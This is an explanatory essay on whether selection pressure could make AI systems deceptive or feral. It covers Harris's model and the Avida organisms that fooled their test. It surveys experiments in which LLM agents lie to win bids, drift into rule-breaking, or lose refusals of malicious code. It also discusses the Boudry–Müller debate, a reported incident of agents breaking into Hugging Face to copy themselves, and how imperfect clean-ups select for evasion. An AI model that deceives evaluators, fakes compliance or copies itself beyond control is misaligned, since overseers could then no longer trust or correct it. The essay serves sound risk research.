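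A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descent grows per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's line has size 3 and B's has size 1. A's line then stays at 3 while B's grows to 2 and then 4, so B's line is larger by the third generation.

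Harris proves that mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself.

The proof works for any fitness level *a* close enough to the maximum. In every generation, locked programs with fitness above *a* multiply by a factor of more than *a*. The rest of the population multiplies by at most *a*, because each program either has fitness no higher than *a* or loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked group therefore takes over, however close *a* is to the maximum.

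Even if every program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, mean fitness can rise and fall forever. A developer who keeps running copies of the best versions so far comes close to meeting the locking condition.

Harris models deception by splitting each program into a capability part and a deception part. Harris assumes that programs redesign the two parts independently and that fitness is the sum of their contributions. Under the same two conditions, total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires both contributions to reach theirs, so selection produces systems that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

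Suppose that capability contributes up to 10 points and deceiving a human judge contributes up to 2:

| System | Capability | Deception | Human judge's score | Objective test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deceptive | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Deceptive and less capable | 9 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

If systems are copied in proportion to the judge's score, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems grows by a factor of 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 per generation. Starting at 1 in 1,000, the deceptive system reaches half the population after about 38 generations. The less capable deceptive system would also overtake the honest one, but it would need about 73 generations. The judge's scores would rise throughout, even though a less capable system was replacing a better one.

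### How far objective criteria reach

As a remedy, Harris proposes basing copying on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. In the example, the honest and deceptive systems then score 10 each, and the less capable one loses.

This removes the advantage of deception but leaves existing deceptive systems in place, so the deceptive system would stay at about 1 in 1,000. If deception reduced its performance by 1%, its numbers relative to the honest system would halve only about every 69 generations.

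Objective criteria suit tasks such as multiplying matrices or making code pass tests. A general AI would also give advice, weigh conflicting evidence and choose between plans, and for much of this the only available evaluator is a person, or a model trained to imitate one. If nine tenths of the score came from an objective test and one tenth from a human judge, the deceptive system would score 10.2 against 10. It would need about 349 generations to reach half the population, instead of 38, and after 80 generations it would be only about 1 in 200. A mostly objective score can therefore protect a short run fairly well, but the deceptive system would still be in the majority by the end of a long one.

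Objective criteria also don't prevent a system from behaving differently when someone tests it. In Avida, Ofria's screen was completely automatic and measured a single number, yet organisms evolved that gave it false readings. Harris claims only that objective criteria could remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators, and accepts that reward hacking would continue.

The model is also very simple. Its AIs don't communicate or adapt their designs to what people do. More importantly, the theorem assumes that deception increases fitness. A judge who caught and discarded deceptive systems often enough would make deception a disadvantage, so experiments are needed to find out whether it increases fitness in practice.

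Harris points out that if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome could be terrible even if the population converged on good systems and nearly all the programs were fine.

### Experiments on self-evolving agents

Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents become deceptive or unsafe as they learn from experience. The main experiments are in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). All three teams call their agents "self-evolving", but most of these agents only revise their own instructions or accumulate memories. The table compares them with Avida.

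| Experiment | What carries over | Selection among variants? | Does the task reward the behaviour by design? | Is it hidden from the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | The organism's code | Yes | Yes, faster replicators leave more copies | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues, bidding | Instructions that the agent rewrites once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, rule-breaking | A record of past choices and rewards | No | Yes | No |
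| Shao and colleagues, coding memory | Strategies drawn from past tasks | No | No | No |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | The arrangement of steps an agent follows | Yes | No | No |

**Bidding for contracts.** Ying and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a client's business. Each agent has a private profile listing its true skills, costs and timetable. In one scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, and neither bidder can honestly promise both. One can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

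OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders wrote. A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compared the bidders' statements with the private profiles and counted false claims. The bidders ran on six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

After a session, one bidder learned the result, reflected on its strategy and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues allowed only one revision and ran the procedure three times for each model. They tested it with explicit permission to deceive and with no instruction about deception.

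The bidders were given no instruction about deception, but they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision, depending on the model, and in 90% to 98% after it. The average number of false claims per session rose from 3.0–3.6 to 3.4–3.9. Most of the deception was therefore present before the revision, which increased it slightly.

Win rates rose much further, from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48%. This increase is hard to interpret. The "before" figures come from sessions in which each side made a single proposal, and no model won more than 12% of those sessions in either bidder's position, although the client was instructed to name one of the two as the winner. The paper also reports a share of turns containing a falsehood that is well below the share of sessions containing one, although the two should be equal when each session has one turn.

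A smaller test compared three kinds of guidance for the revision, using ten scenarios and three models, all with permission to deceive. The neutral guidance was only to reflect on the result. The honesty guidance was not to lie, because getting caught would ruin the agent's reputation. The deception guidance was that strict honesty was a disadvantage and that ethics came second to winning.

With deception guidance, Kimi won 90% of its sessions. With honesty guidance, Gemini won all of its sessions, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance, although they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret this as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of false claims. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well an honest bidder would do.

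When strategies developed in one scenario were tried in nine others, the deception-guided versions of Gemini and Qwen won every time, and the honesty-guided version of Qwen won 67% of the time. This is the most relevant result for selection, because a strategy that works in many settings would spread more easily than one that works in only one. But the experiment had no population and no copying, so no strategy could spread.

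**Breaking rules for reward.** Han and colleagues gave agents a role and a rule, and rewarded breaking the rule more than following it. For example, one agent played a baker who had to buy flour only from Store A, although Store B was cheaper. They ran each of 64 test prompts, drawn from 16 such situations, for six rounds, adding the agent's earlier choices and rewards to its prompt. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some versions had first been trained to follow the rules, using either GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

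| Model | Rule-breaking in round 1 | Rule-breaking in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen with DPO | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen with GRPO | 23.4% | 46.9% |
| Llama | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama with DPO | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama with GRPO | 7.8% | 20.3% |

The training helped, but experience then undid part of its effect. In the best case, Llama with GRPO, violations rose from 5 to 13 of the 64 prompts. The agents broke the rules openly, so this is evidence of drift toward whatever is rewarded, not of deception.

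Han and colleagues also had groups of eight agents play a game they describe as "collusion". If enough agents joined in, all eight gained, but if too few did, those who had joined lost money. In one run that needed four participants, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the first attempt failed, participation often fell to almost nothing. This shows how quickly a strategy can spread by imitation, but the word "collusion" is misleading, because the prompt shown in the paper asks the agents whether to invest in a shared pool.

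A 2026 revision of the paper adds bargaining tests in 87 scenarios, where some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down. Over six rounds, violations rose in Qwen3-4B-Thinking but stayed low in the version trained with DPO. Even proposing no change could count as a violation, so some violations may have been attempts at compromise.

An agent can become less safe as it gains skill. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write malicious code, using the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had these memories and 54.4% with them. Telling it to treat the memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

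In another test, they wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked a shortcut to high ratings, such as giving refunds that customers hadn't asked for. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. These cases rewarded the shortcut by design, but a longer customer service simulation began with an empty record and ran for 100 rounds. The agent stayed safe until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

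Only the workflow experiment involved selection among variants. A system called AFlow revised an agent's workflow for coding problems over 20 iterations, and Shao and colleagues kept the version that scored best on ordinary programming tasks. The share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

The winning workflow looked harmless. It wrote three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one. For one malicious request, it rejected a program that only printed messages imitating an attack and chose one that communicated with an attacker's server. The search never scored refusals, so selection did nothing to preserve them. This is good evidence that selection can damage an unscored safety property within 20 steps, though it comes from one workflow and one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The workflow didn't hide anything, and a test for refusals exposed the problem immediately.

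None of these experiments shows language-model agents spreading through a population because they deceive. Ying and colleagues measured deception but did not apply selection. The AFlow test did apply selection, but it involved no deception.

### The objection that deception is narrative

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry argues that it is too early to say that language models deceive at all. Boudry attributes most apparent deception to the models' ability to continue a story. They learned from text written by people, who often lie, so they produce lies where a person might lie. A model continuing a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say, just as a model continuing a romance novel will write declarations of love.

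Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention. He would expect deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations if deceptiveness were heritable and useful in the environment where selection actually happens. But he thinks current models face the opposite pressure, because developers retrain models that behave deceptively and select against the behaviour in later releases.

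The bidding experiment fits his account well. Its prompts cast the model as a bidder who needs to win and can't do so honestly, and the models lied in most sessions before they had revised anything. When researchers asked the agents to assess their own statements, the agents given neutral or honesty guidance recognised every falsehood the auditor found. This suggests the false claims weren't mistakes, but a model playing a dishonest bidder would also know which of its statements were lies.

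Avida fully meets Boudry's standard because the organisms' trick was heritable, helped them replicate, and spread over generations. The organisms had no exposure to stories, so they can't have learned the trick from them. Avida can't show that the same thing has happened to language models, and Boudry is right that the evidence so far doesn't show it either.

The narrative explanation would be less reassuring if someone did put such models through selection, because selection depends only on whether a behaviour gets a system copied, not on where the behaviour came from. A lie that began as imitation of a novel raises a judge's score as much as one that serves a plan. Blind mutation took time to produce organisms that could recognise Ofria's test, but a language model can supply deceptive variants in the first generation because it has already learned from human examples.

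Much then depends on Boudry's other claim, that developers select against deception. In the earlier example, the deceptive system scored 12 and the honest one 10. If the evaluator catches and discards the deceptive system with probability q in each generation, that system's expected score is 12(1 − q), which is below 10 when q is more than one in six. Moderately good detection would therefore be enough for honesty to win, and developers who look for deception may well catch the obvious kinds that often.

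But a variant that evaluators catch only 5% of the time has an expected score of 11.4, so it would still beat the honest system. Screening out clumsy deception leaves such variants with less competition, as Ofria's first screen did. Boudry also cites improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that developers' efforts are working. Those scores are reasonable evidence against open misbehaviour, but systems that behave well only during tests would produce the same scores.

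Ofria succeeded once he tracked every line of descent continuously, which was possible because a replication rate is a single number that a computer can record. Honesty is harder to monitor. The auditor in the bidding experiment could count lies only because the researchers had written down the truth about each bidder in advance.

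## Who controls reproduction: breeding and open ecosystems

Avida's digital organisms benefited from hiding their copying speed from Ofria's test only because they copied themselves. If people had done all the copying, faster organisms would have had no advantage. The danger of an evolved AI may therefore depend on who controls its reproduction.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a well-known argument that AI has no drive to dominate anyone because it never evolved. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so people can give it whatever goals they like.

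This does not reassure us about an AI that did evolve. But the animals Zador and LeCun mention suggest that even evolution need not produce a drive to dominate. Male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Natural selection favoured different behaviour in each sex.

### Lewontin's conditions

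In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough for natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, gives them as follows:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Offspring tend to inherit whatever made their parents more or less successful.

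Suppose 100 out of 1,000 software agents restart themselves after a crash. Each of these leaves three copies, and each of the other 900 leaves two. If copies inherit the trait, its share rises from 10% to about 14% (300 of 2,100) in one generation and passes half in the sixth. If each copy instead has a 10% chance of getting the trait regardless of its parent, the share stays at about 10% in every generation.

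The conditions for evolution don't specify where the differences between individuals come from, or who or what determines which individuals reproduce. They hold both when a farmer breeds only the calmest bulls and when a drought kills the thirstiest plants.

### What happened in Tierra

Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He started it with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and he allowed copying errors. When memory filled up, the system deleted old and faulty programs. Ray set no task and wrote no fitness function, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

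Parasites soon evolved. One had only 45 instructions, because it had lost the code for copying itself and ran a neighbour's instead. If copying time is proportional to length, such a parasite can make 16 copies in the time the original takes to make nine. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others became parasites of the parasites. When a parasite tried to run their copying code, they used its processor time to copy themselves.

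According to Boudry, such systems also produce deception and frequency-dependent selection, where the value of a trait depends on how common it is. For example, a parasite does well while hosts are plentiful but badly once it has crowded them out.

Like Avida, Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without intelligence. Müller and colleagues conclude more broadly from decades of such experiments that selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. That seems fair for worlds like Ray's, where success depended only on copying. Whether it applies to commercial AI depends on how much success there depends on copying.

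### Does the market already select for selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI developers already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, customers adopt some more than others, and features of the successful ones reappear in the next generation.

*The Selfish Machine* reports Hendrycks's argument that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where others return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from AI far more capable than themselves. He also expects companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to their AI, because those that hold back will lose to rivals. The agents that win this contest would tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints",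 even if nobody wanted that outcome.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but they deny that it will therefore produce selfish AI. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection that includes dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection nobody directs. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing.

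A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. AI so far is domesticated by this definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with variations. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while fully controlling how it reproduces.

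Natural selection comes in degrees, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith represents with "Darwinian spaces". These place evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how smoothly reproductive success varies with small changes in traits. Clear cases of natural selection lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further away.

AI development differs from clear cases of Darwinian evolution in at least three ways. Engineers make large changes instead of small ones. They also borrow features from rival systems, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which variations to make and which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of which systems to keep matters more than the choice of variations, because intelligent selectors can steer evolution even if the variations are random.

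The framework helps show why biological analogies may mislead, but it doesn't establish how far a population can move toward the Darwinian end before selfishness begins to spread. Boudry and Friederich rely on the history of other technologies to address that question. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

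A customer may never find out that an AI system gave bad advice, though, whereas a plane crash is hard to conceal. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is more opaque than a reactor and has far more uses, so regulators can't list its failure modes as easily. They answer that old-fashioned plant breeders also worked without understanding heredity. This is only partly reassuring, since they mention that breeders' potatoes often turned out poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

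### Why breeding for intelligence may be different

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry challenge the comparison with domestic animals in their paper on evolvable AI, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They accept that breeder selection and ecosystem selection differ fundamentally, and that most evolutionary methods in AI still use breeder selection. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, their examples include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve instructions for language models, and AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered basic machine-learning ideas by evolving short programs.

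Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that this makes AI both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

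Boudry replies with the example of chess programs, which people have selected for strength for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. In his view, a desire for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example is good evidence that skill doesn't bring a drive to escape. It is much weaker evidence about the ability to escape, because chess skill wouldn't help a program get out of a computer, while skill at writing software or persuading people would. Breeding for general intelligence may therefore leave a system's goals unchanged but make any mistake in them harder to correct. The press release's claim about ability is much better supported than its claim about probability.

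Müller and colleagues also think AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without having a brain. AI and people use some of the same resources, so a program that copied itself efficiently enough would eventually divert resources that people need. It might also evolve faster than any organism, because AI can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself without relying on chance mutations.

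### How imperfect control selects for resistance

When an antibiotic kills most but not all bacteria, the resistant ones survive and multiply. Müller and colleagues expect that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will likewise select most strongly for AI that evades it.

Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading across the internet, and 100 of them can survive a clean-up that deletes 99% of the rest. The clean-up leaves about 10,000 ordinary copies and 100 resistant ones. If both kinds then multiply equally fast until there are a million again, resistant copies make up 1% of the population, up from 0.01%. A second clean-up leaves about equal numbers of each, and a third leaves about 100 resistant copies for every ordinary one.

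If a weaker clean-up deleted only half of the ordinary copies each round, the resistant ones would take 14 rounds to become the majority. Strong but imperfect control therefore makes resistance spread faster than weak control does.

A clean-up is much more likely to work when there are few copies. If the program has made only 100 copies, there is about a 99% chance that none is resistant. A clean-up then leaves one copy on average, and a second clean-up straight afterwards will probably remove it. The calculation assumes that resistance is rare and doesn't arise in response to a clean-up. A program that could detect a clean-up and rewrite its own code could become resistant even if no copy was resistant at the start.

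Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate but doubts that it would end the world. He compares it to computer viruses, some of which alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have fought them for decades, and no virus has caused a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that people would have obedient AI to help them hunt the feral kind. He acknowledges human beings as an exception, since they wiped out several species of large animals.

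Defenders have a good record against computer viruses, which is reassuring about malicious programs that people write. That record is weaker evidence about programs that evolve because, as *The Selfish Machine* points out, most computer viruses don't mutate. They change only when a person changes them, so they are a marginal case of natural selection.

Feral animals may be a better comparison. The review *Getting Back to Nature* describes how domestication can leave animals and plants poorly suited to the wild, though some thrive there anyway, to people's frustration. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because selection has to work with what earlier breeding left behind. Escaped AI might likewise keep much of its training for a while, and how long would depend on whether that training helped or hindered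 copying.

### Many breeders, or an ecology?

Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues argue that this resembles ecology more than farming. A company may select for docility, but website operators then select for engagement, criminals for the ability to evade filters, and hobbyists for whatever they enjoy.

Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which is how most crops and dogs came about. Medieval farmers each selected for their own purposes, with no central programme. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type if its breeders are diverse. If criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from what the criminals want, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit.

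Diversity among selectors protects against traits that only some of them favour, but not against traits they all favour. Suppose 100 hobbyists each breed a chatbot to a different taste. No single personality takes over. But if all 100 are also a little reluctant to delete a chatbot that seems fond of them, apparent fondness will spread in every line, even though none of them set out to breed for it. This is close to what Darwin called "unconscious selection", which *The Selfish Machine* discusses as a halfway stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

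Whether a person still decides on each copy matters more than whether the process is called breeding or ecology, because people who make that decision can change their minds. The two sides disagree for a similar reason about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people still set its benchmarks.

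### The exchange of 2026

Boudry published his criticism, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in Quillette in May 2026, and a condensed version appeared in *PNAS* that summer. In their reply, dated 2 July, Müller and colleagues first appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, they think policy should be based on the worst outcome in that range.

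Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also kill people. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused more often. He accepts that precaution might be justified for risks that are truly catastrophic and irreversible.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the proposed restriction. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm, since few people have a legitimate use for them. Müller and colleagues also want central human control over all AI reproduction, and the institute says in its press release that this control must be "absolute and complete". That would presumably end freely downloadable models, which many people use for good purposes, so it needs a much stronger justification than the ban does.

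The reply also argues that breeding itself can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, or "phenotype". Behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry agrees that this is somewhat risky, but says that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a bad batch of potatoes could poison only the people who ate it, whereas an AI system with a rare fault may already be running in millions of copies when the fault appears.

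Boudry says that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't understand them either, but its genes become more common when the deception works. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of deception doesn't matter. Once an AI system can manipulate people, it could use them to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variations. That would make ecosystem selection possible even if selection played no part in the original deception.

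Their most concrete evidence is that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour. But it shows that AI systems can now copy themselves, and Boudry's reassurance depends on only people doing the copying.

One of Boudry's readers described the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as functional self-preservation and replication. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. By Lewontin's conditions, this was natural selection only if the agents that did best at breaking in also left more descendants, which inherited whatever made them good at it. But the break-in does show that many copies of an AI can act outside human control at once, which an ecosystem would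 require.

Both sides agree that undirected evolution of AI in the open would be dangerous, that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry even finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. The two sides disagree about how close that is and how much damage it would do.

### When selection favours helping people

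Neither side calculates what selection would favour in a population that depends partly on people and partly on itself. Lo and Zhao try to do so with a mathematical model in a paper dated 18 November 2026.

The model describes competing lineages of AI, each made up of many instances that share weights and infrastructure. In any generation, an instance can put all its resources into making more instances, or it can be "aligned", which here means spending a fraction c of those resources on a service to people, whatever its motives.

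In each generation, there is a probability p that a failure, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a loss of power, hits every instance of a lineage at once. The instances then leave descendants only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself.

Take the simplest case, in which people restore only aligned instances and the lineage can't restore itself. Let f be the aligned share of the lineage. In a normal generation the lineage multiplies by m(1 − cf), where m is the number of descendants left by an instance that keeps everything for itself. After a failure it multiplies by fh, where h is the number of descendants a restored instance leaves. Its average rate of growth over many generations is

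p ln(fh) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf)).

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. Here f is the fraction of instances that are aligned, p is the chance of a failure in each generation, and c is the share of its resources that an aligned instance spends helping people. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping people takes 10% of an instance's resources, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is 20% aligned. A lineage with no aligned instances grows faster until the first failure and then disappears. Selection can therefore favour helping people even though it slows growth in normal times.

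People also make mistakes. Let s be the probability that they restore an aligned instance and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-serving one, and let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to do so. The favoured share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The table uses the same 2% and 10%.

| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | Ability to restore itself (a) | Aligned share that selection favours |
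|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Insurance is therefore a fragile basis for alignment. It produces no alignment when people choose the right instances to restore 85% of the time, or when they choose perfectly but the AI is about a fifth as good at restoring instances as they are. If people restore instances at random, selection never favours alignment, however much AI depends on them, because a lineage that makes humanity richer shares the benefit with every rival lineage but makes the sacrifice alone.

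Regular rewards work much better. Selection favours full alignment if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward people give in normal times, as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. With 95% accuracy (s = 0.95) and a 10% cost (c = 0.1), a reward of about 11% of normal earnings is enough.

Lo and Zhao show several ways alignment can later disappear. Restoring itself may take a lineage fewer resources than helping people does, and the lineage then switches abruptly away from helping. A growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human help, until each instance gets too little for it to matter. People may also stop judging carefully, because judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

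Partial alignment may also not be enough for people to survive. In one set of simulations, where AI could restore itself fairly well, people needed at least 32% of AI instances to be aligned. Alignment reached the safe level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened. In the model, AI that can't restore itself never drives people to extinction, because a shrinking human population leaves the AI exposed to the next failure.

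Direct control has limits here too. If people penalise AI instances that look self-serving but sometimes misjudge them, weak penalties change nothing. Very strong penalties favour lineages that fake compliance or evade control. Only moderate penalties favour real compliance, and that compliance erodes once the controls end.

The survival results deserve little weight as forecasts, because the model simply assumes that self-serving AI reduces human population growth and because ten human generations is at least 250 years. The results about what selection favors depend less on those assumptions. They also address a weakness in Boudry's domestication argument by showing how accurate the breeders have to be, since an accuracy of 85% achieves nothing in this example.

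### Limiting reproduction

Roboticists were considering how to control reproduction some years before this debate. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) discusses physical robots that could reproduce with the help of 3D printers and automated assembly. Such robots wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do harm. They might multiply quickly and use up resources, or a robot bred for a useful task might cut up car tires because it needed the rubber.

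Their main proposal is to allow reproduction only in a central facility, where people could count the robots, limit the number built each day, test new ones before release and shut everything down with a "kill switch". People could also inspect the digital design of each new robot and destroy it before the robot was built. If ten robots doubled in number every week, there would be about ten million after 20 weeks, while a facility limited to ten a day would have added only 1,400.

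Eiben and colleagues expect evolution to work against these controls. Robots might stop reporting what they do, so each should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility, but people could guard against this by controlling the supply of some essential part. Robots might also evolve big eyes or appealing sounds that make their keepers hesitate to switch them off. Building in safe goals wouldn't be enough because goals can change from one generation to the next, so somebody would have to check every new robot.

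This plan suits robots better than software. A robot needs motors, batteries and a factory, which people can count, whereas a program needs only a computer with room for it. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over large amounts of computing power, but this control becomes less effective as ordinary machines become able to run useful models.

Müller and colleagues propose treating variants of a model as genetic material. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this into rules that an auditor could check. Developers of powerful agents would record the descent of each agent's prompts, memories, tools and modified weights. The rules would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require every variant to carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

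### Signs that breeding is giving way to an ecosystem

Rana and Singh also list five properties to look for in a system of agents. Each can change gradually, so the shift from breeding to an ecosystem may have no obvious start.

| Property | While people are breeding AI | As an ecosystem develops |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | People approve new copies | Agents start copies or rent servers themselves |
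| Inheritance | Developers can trace what each version received | Memories, tools and modified weights pass between agents without records |
| Variation | Developers make or review the changes | Agents rewrite or merge themselves while in use |
| Selection | Benchmarks and reviews decide what people keep | Earnings, engagement or evading removal decide what spreads |
| Access | Agents work in closed test environments | Agents can use browsers, cloud accounts or robots |

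One property alone means little, because many ordinary agents can use a browser and some keep memories between tasks. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. It has variation and a kind of inheritance, but it is one agent rather than a population. The combination to watch for is agents that inherit changes and make more copies of themselves when those changes work, without anyone deciding they should.

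Once a program is spreading, people could measure what share of its copies survives each clean-up. If the clean-up stays the same, a worm that doesn't evolve should survive at about the same rate every time. In the earlier example with a million copies, the share that survives is 1% in the first clean-up, 2% in the second and 50% in the third, so it gives almost no warning. Testing the survivors of the first clean-up for resistance would reveal the problem sooner, because about one in 100 of them would be resistant, compared with one in 10,000 copies before the clean-up.

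## Understanding evolved systems and limiting the search

When tests can't establish what a system will do, its developers can try to inspect how it works. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this may fail for evolved systems. They imagine a bank that uses a learned algorithm to approve mortgages. The algorithm isn't given applicants' race, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If directed evolution produced the algorithm, they write, it may be "nearly impossible to understand" why. If it were a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses to identify people from poor areas.

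They say the same of complicated neural networks, so the criticism isn't specific to evolution. Comparing evolution with decision trees also confuses a search method with a kind of result. Evolutionary search can produce decision trees, which are as easy to read as any others of their size. How hard an evolved system is to understand depends heavily on what its designers let the search build.

### The evolved tone detector

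The most famous opaque design came from a search with very few limits. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip made of small logic cells that an engineer can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other.

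This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, but the waves last roughly 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits determined what they did and how they connected. A computer loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored the difference in average output between the two frequencies. The best candidate in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

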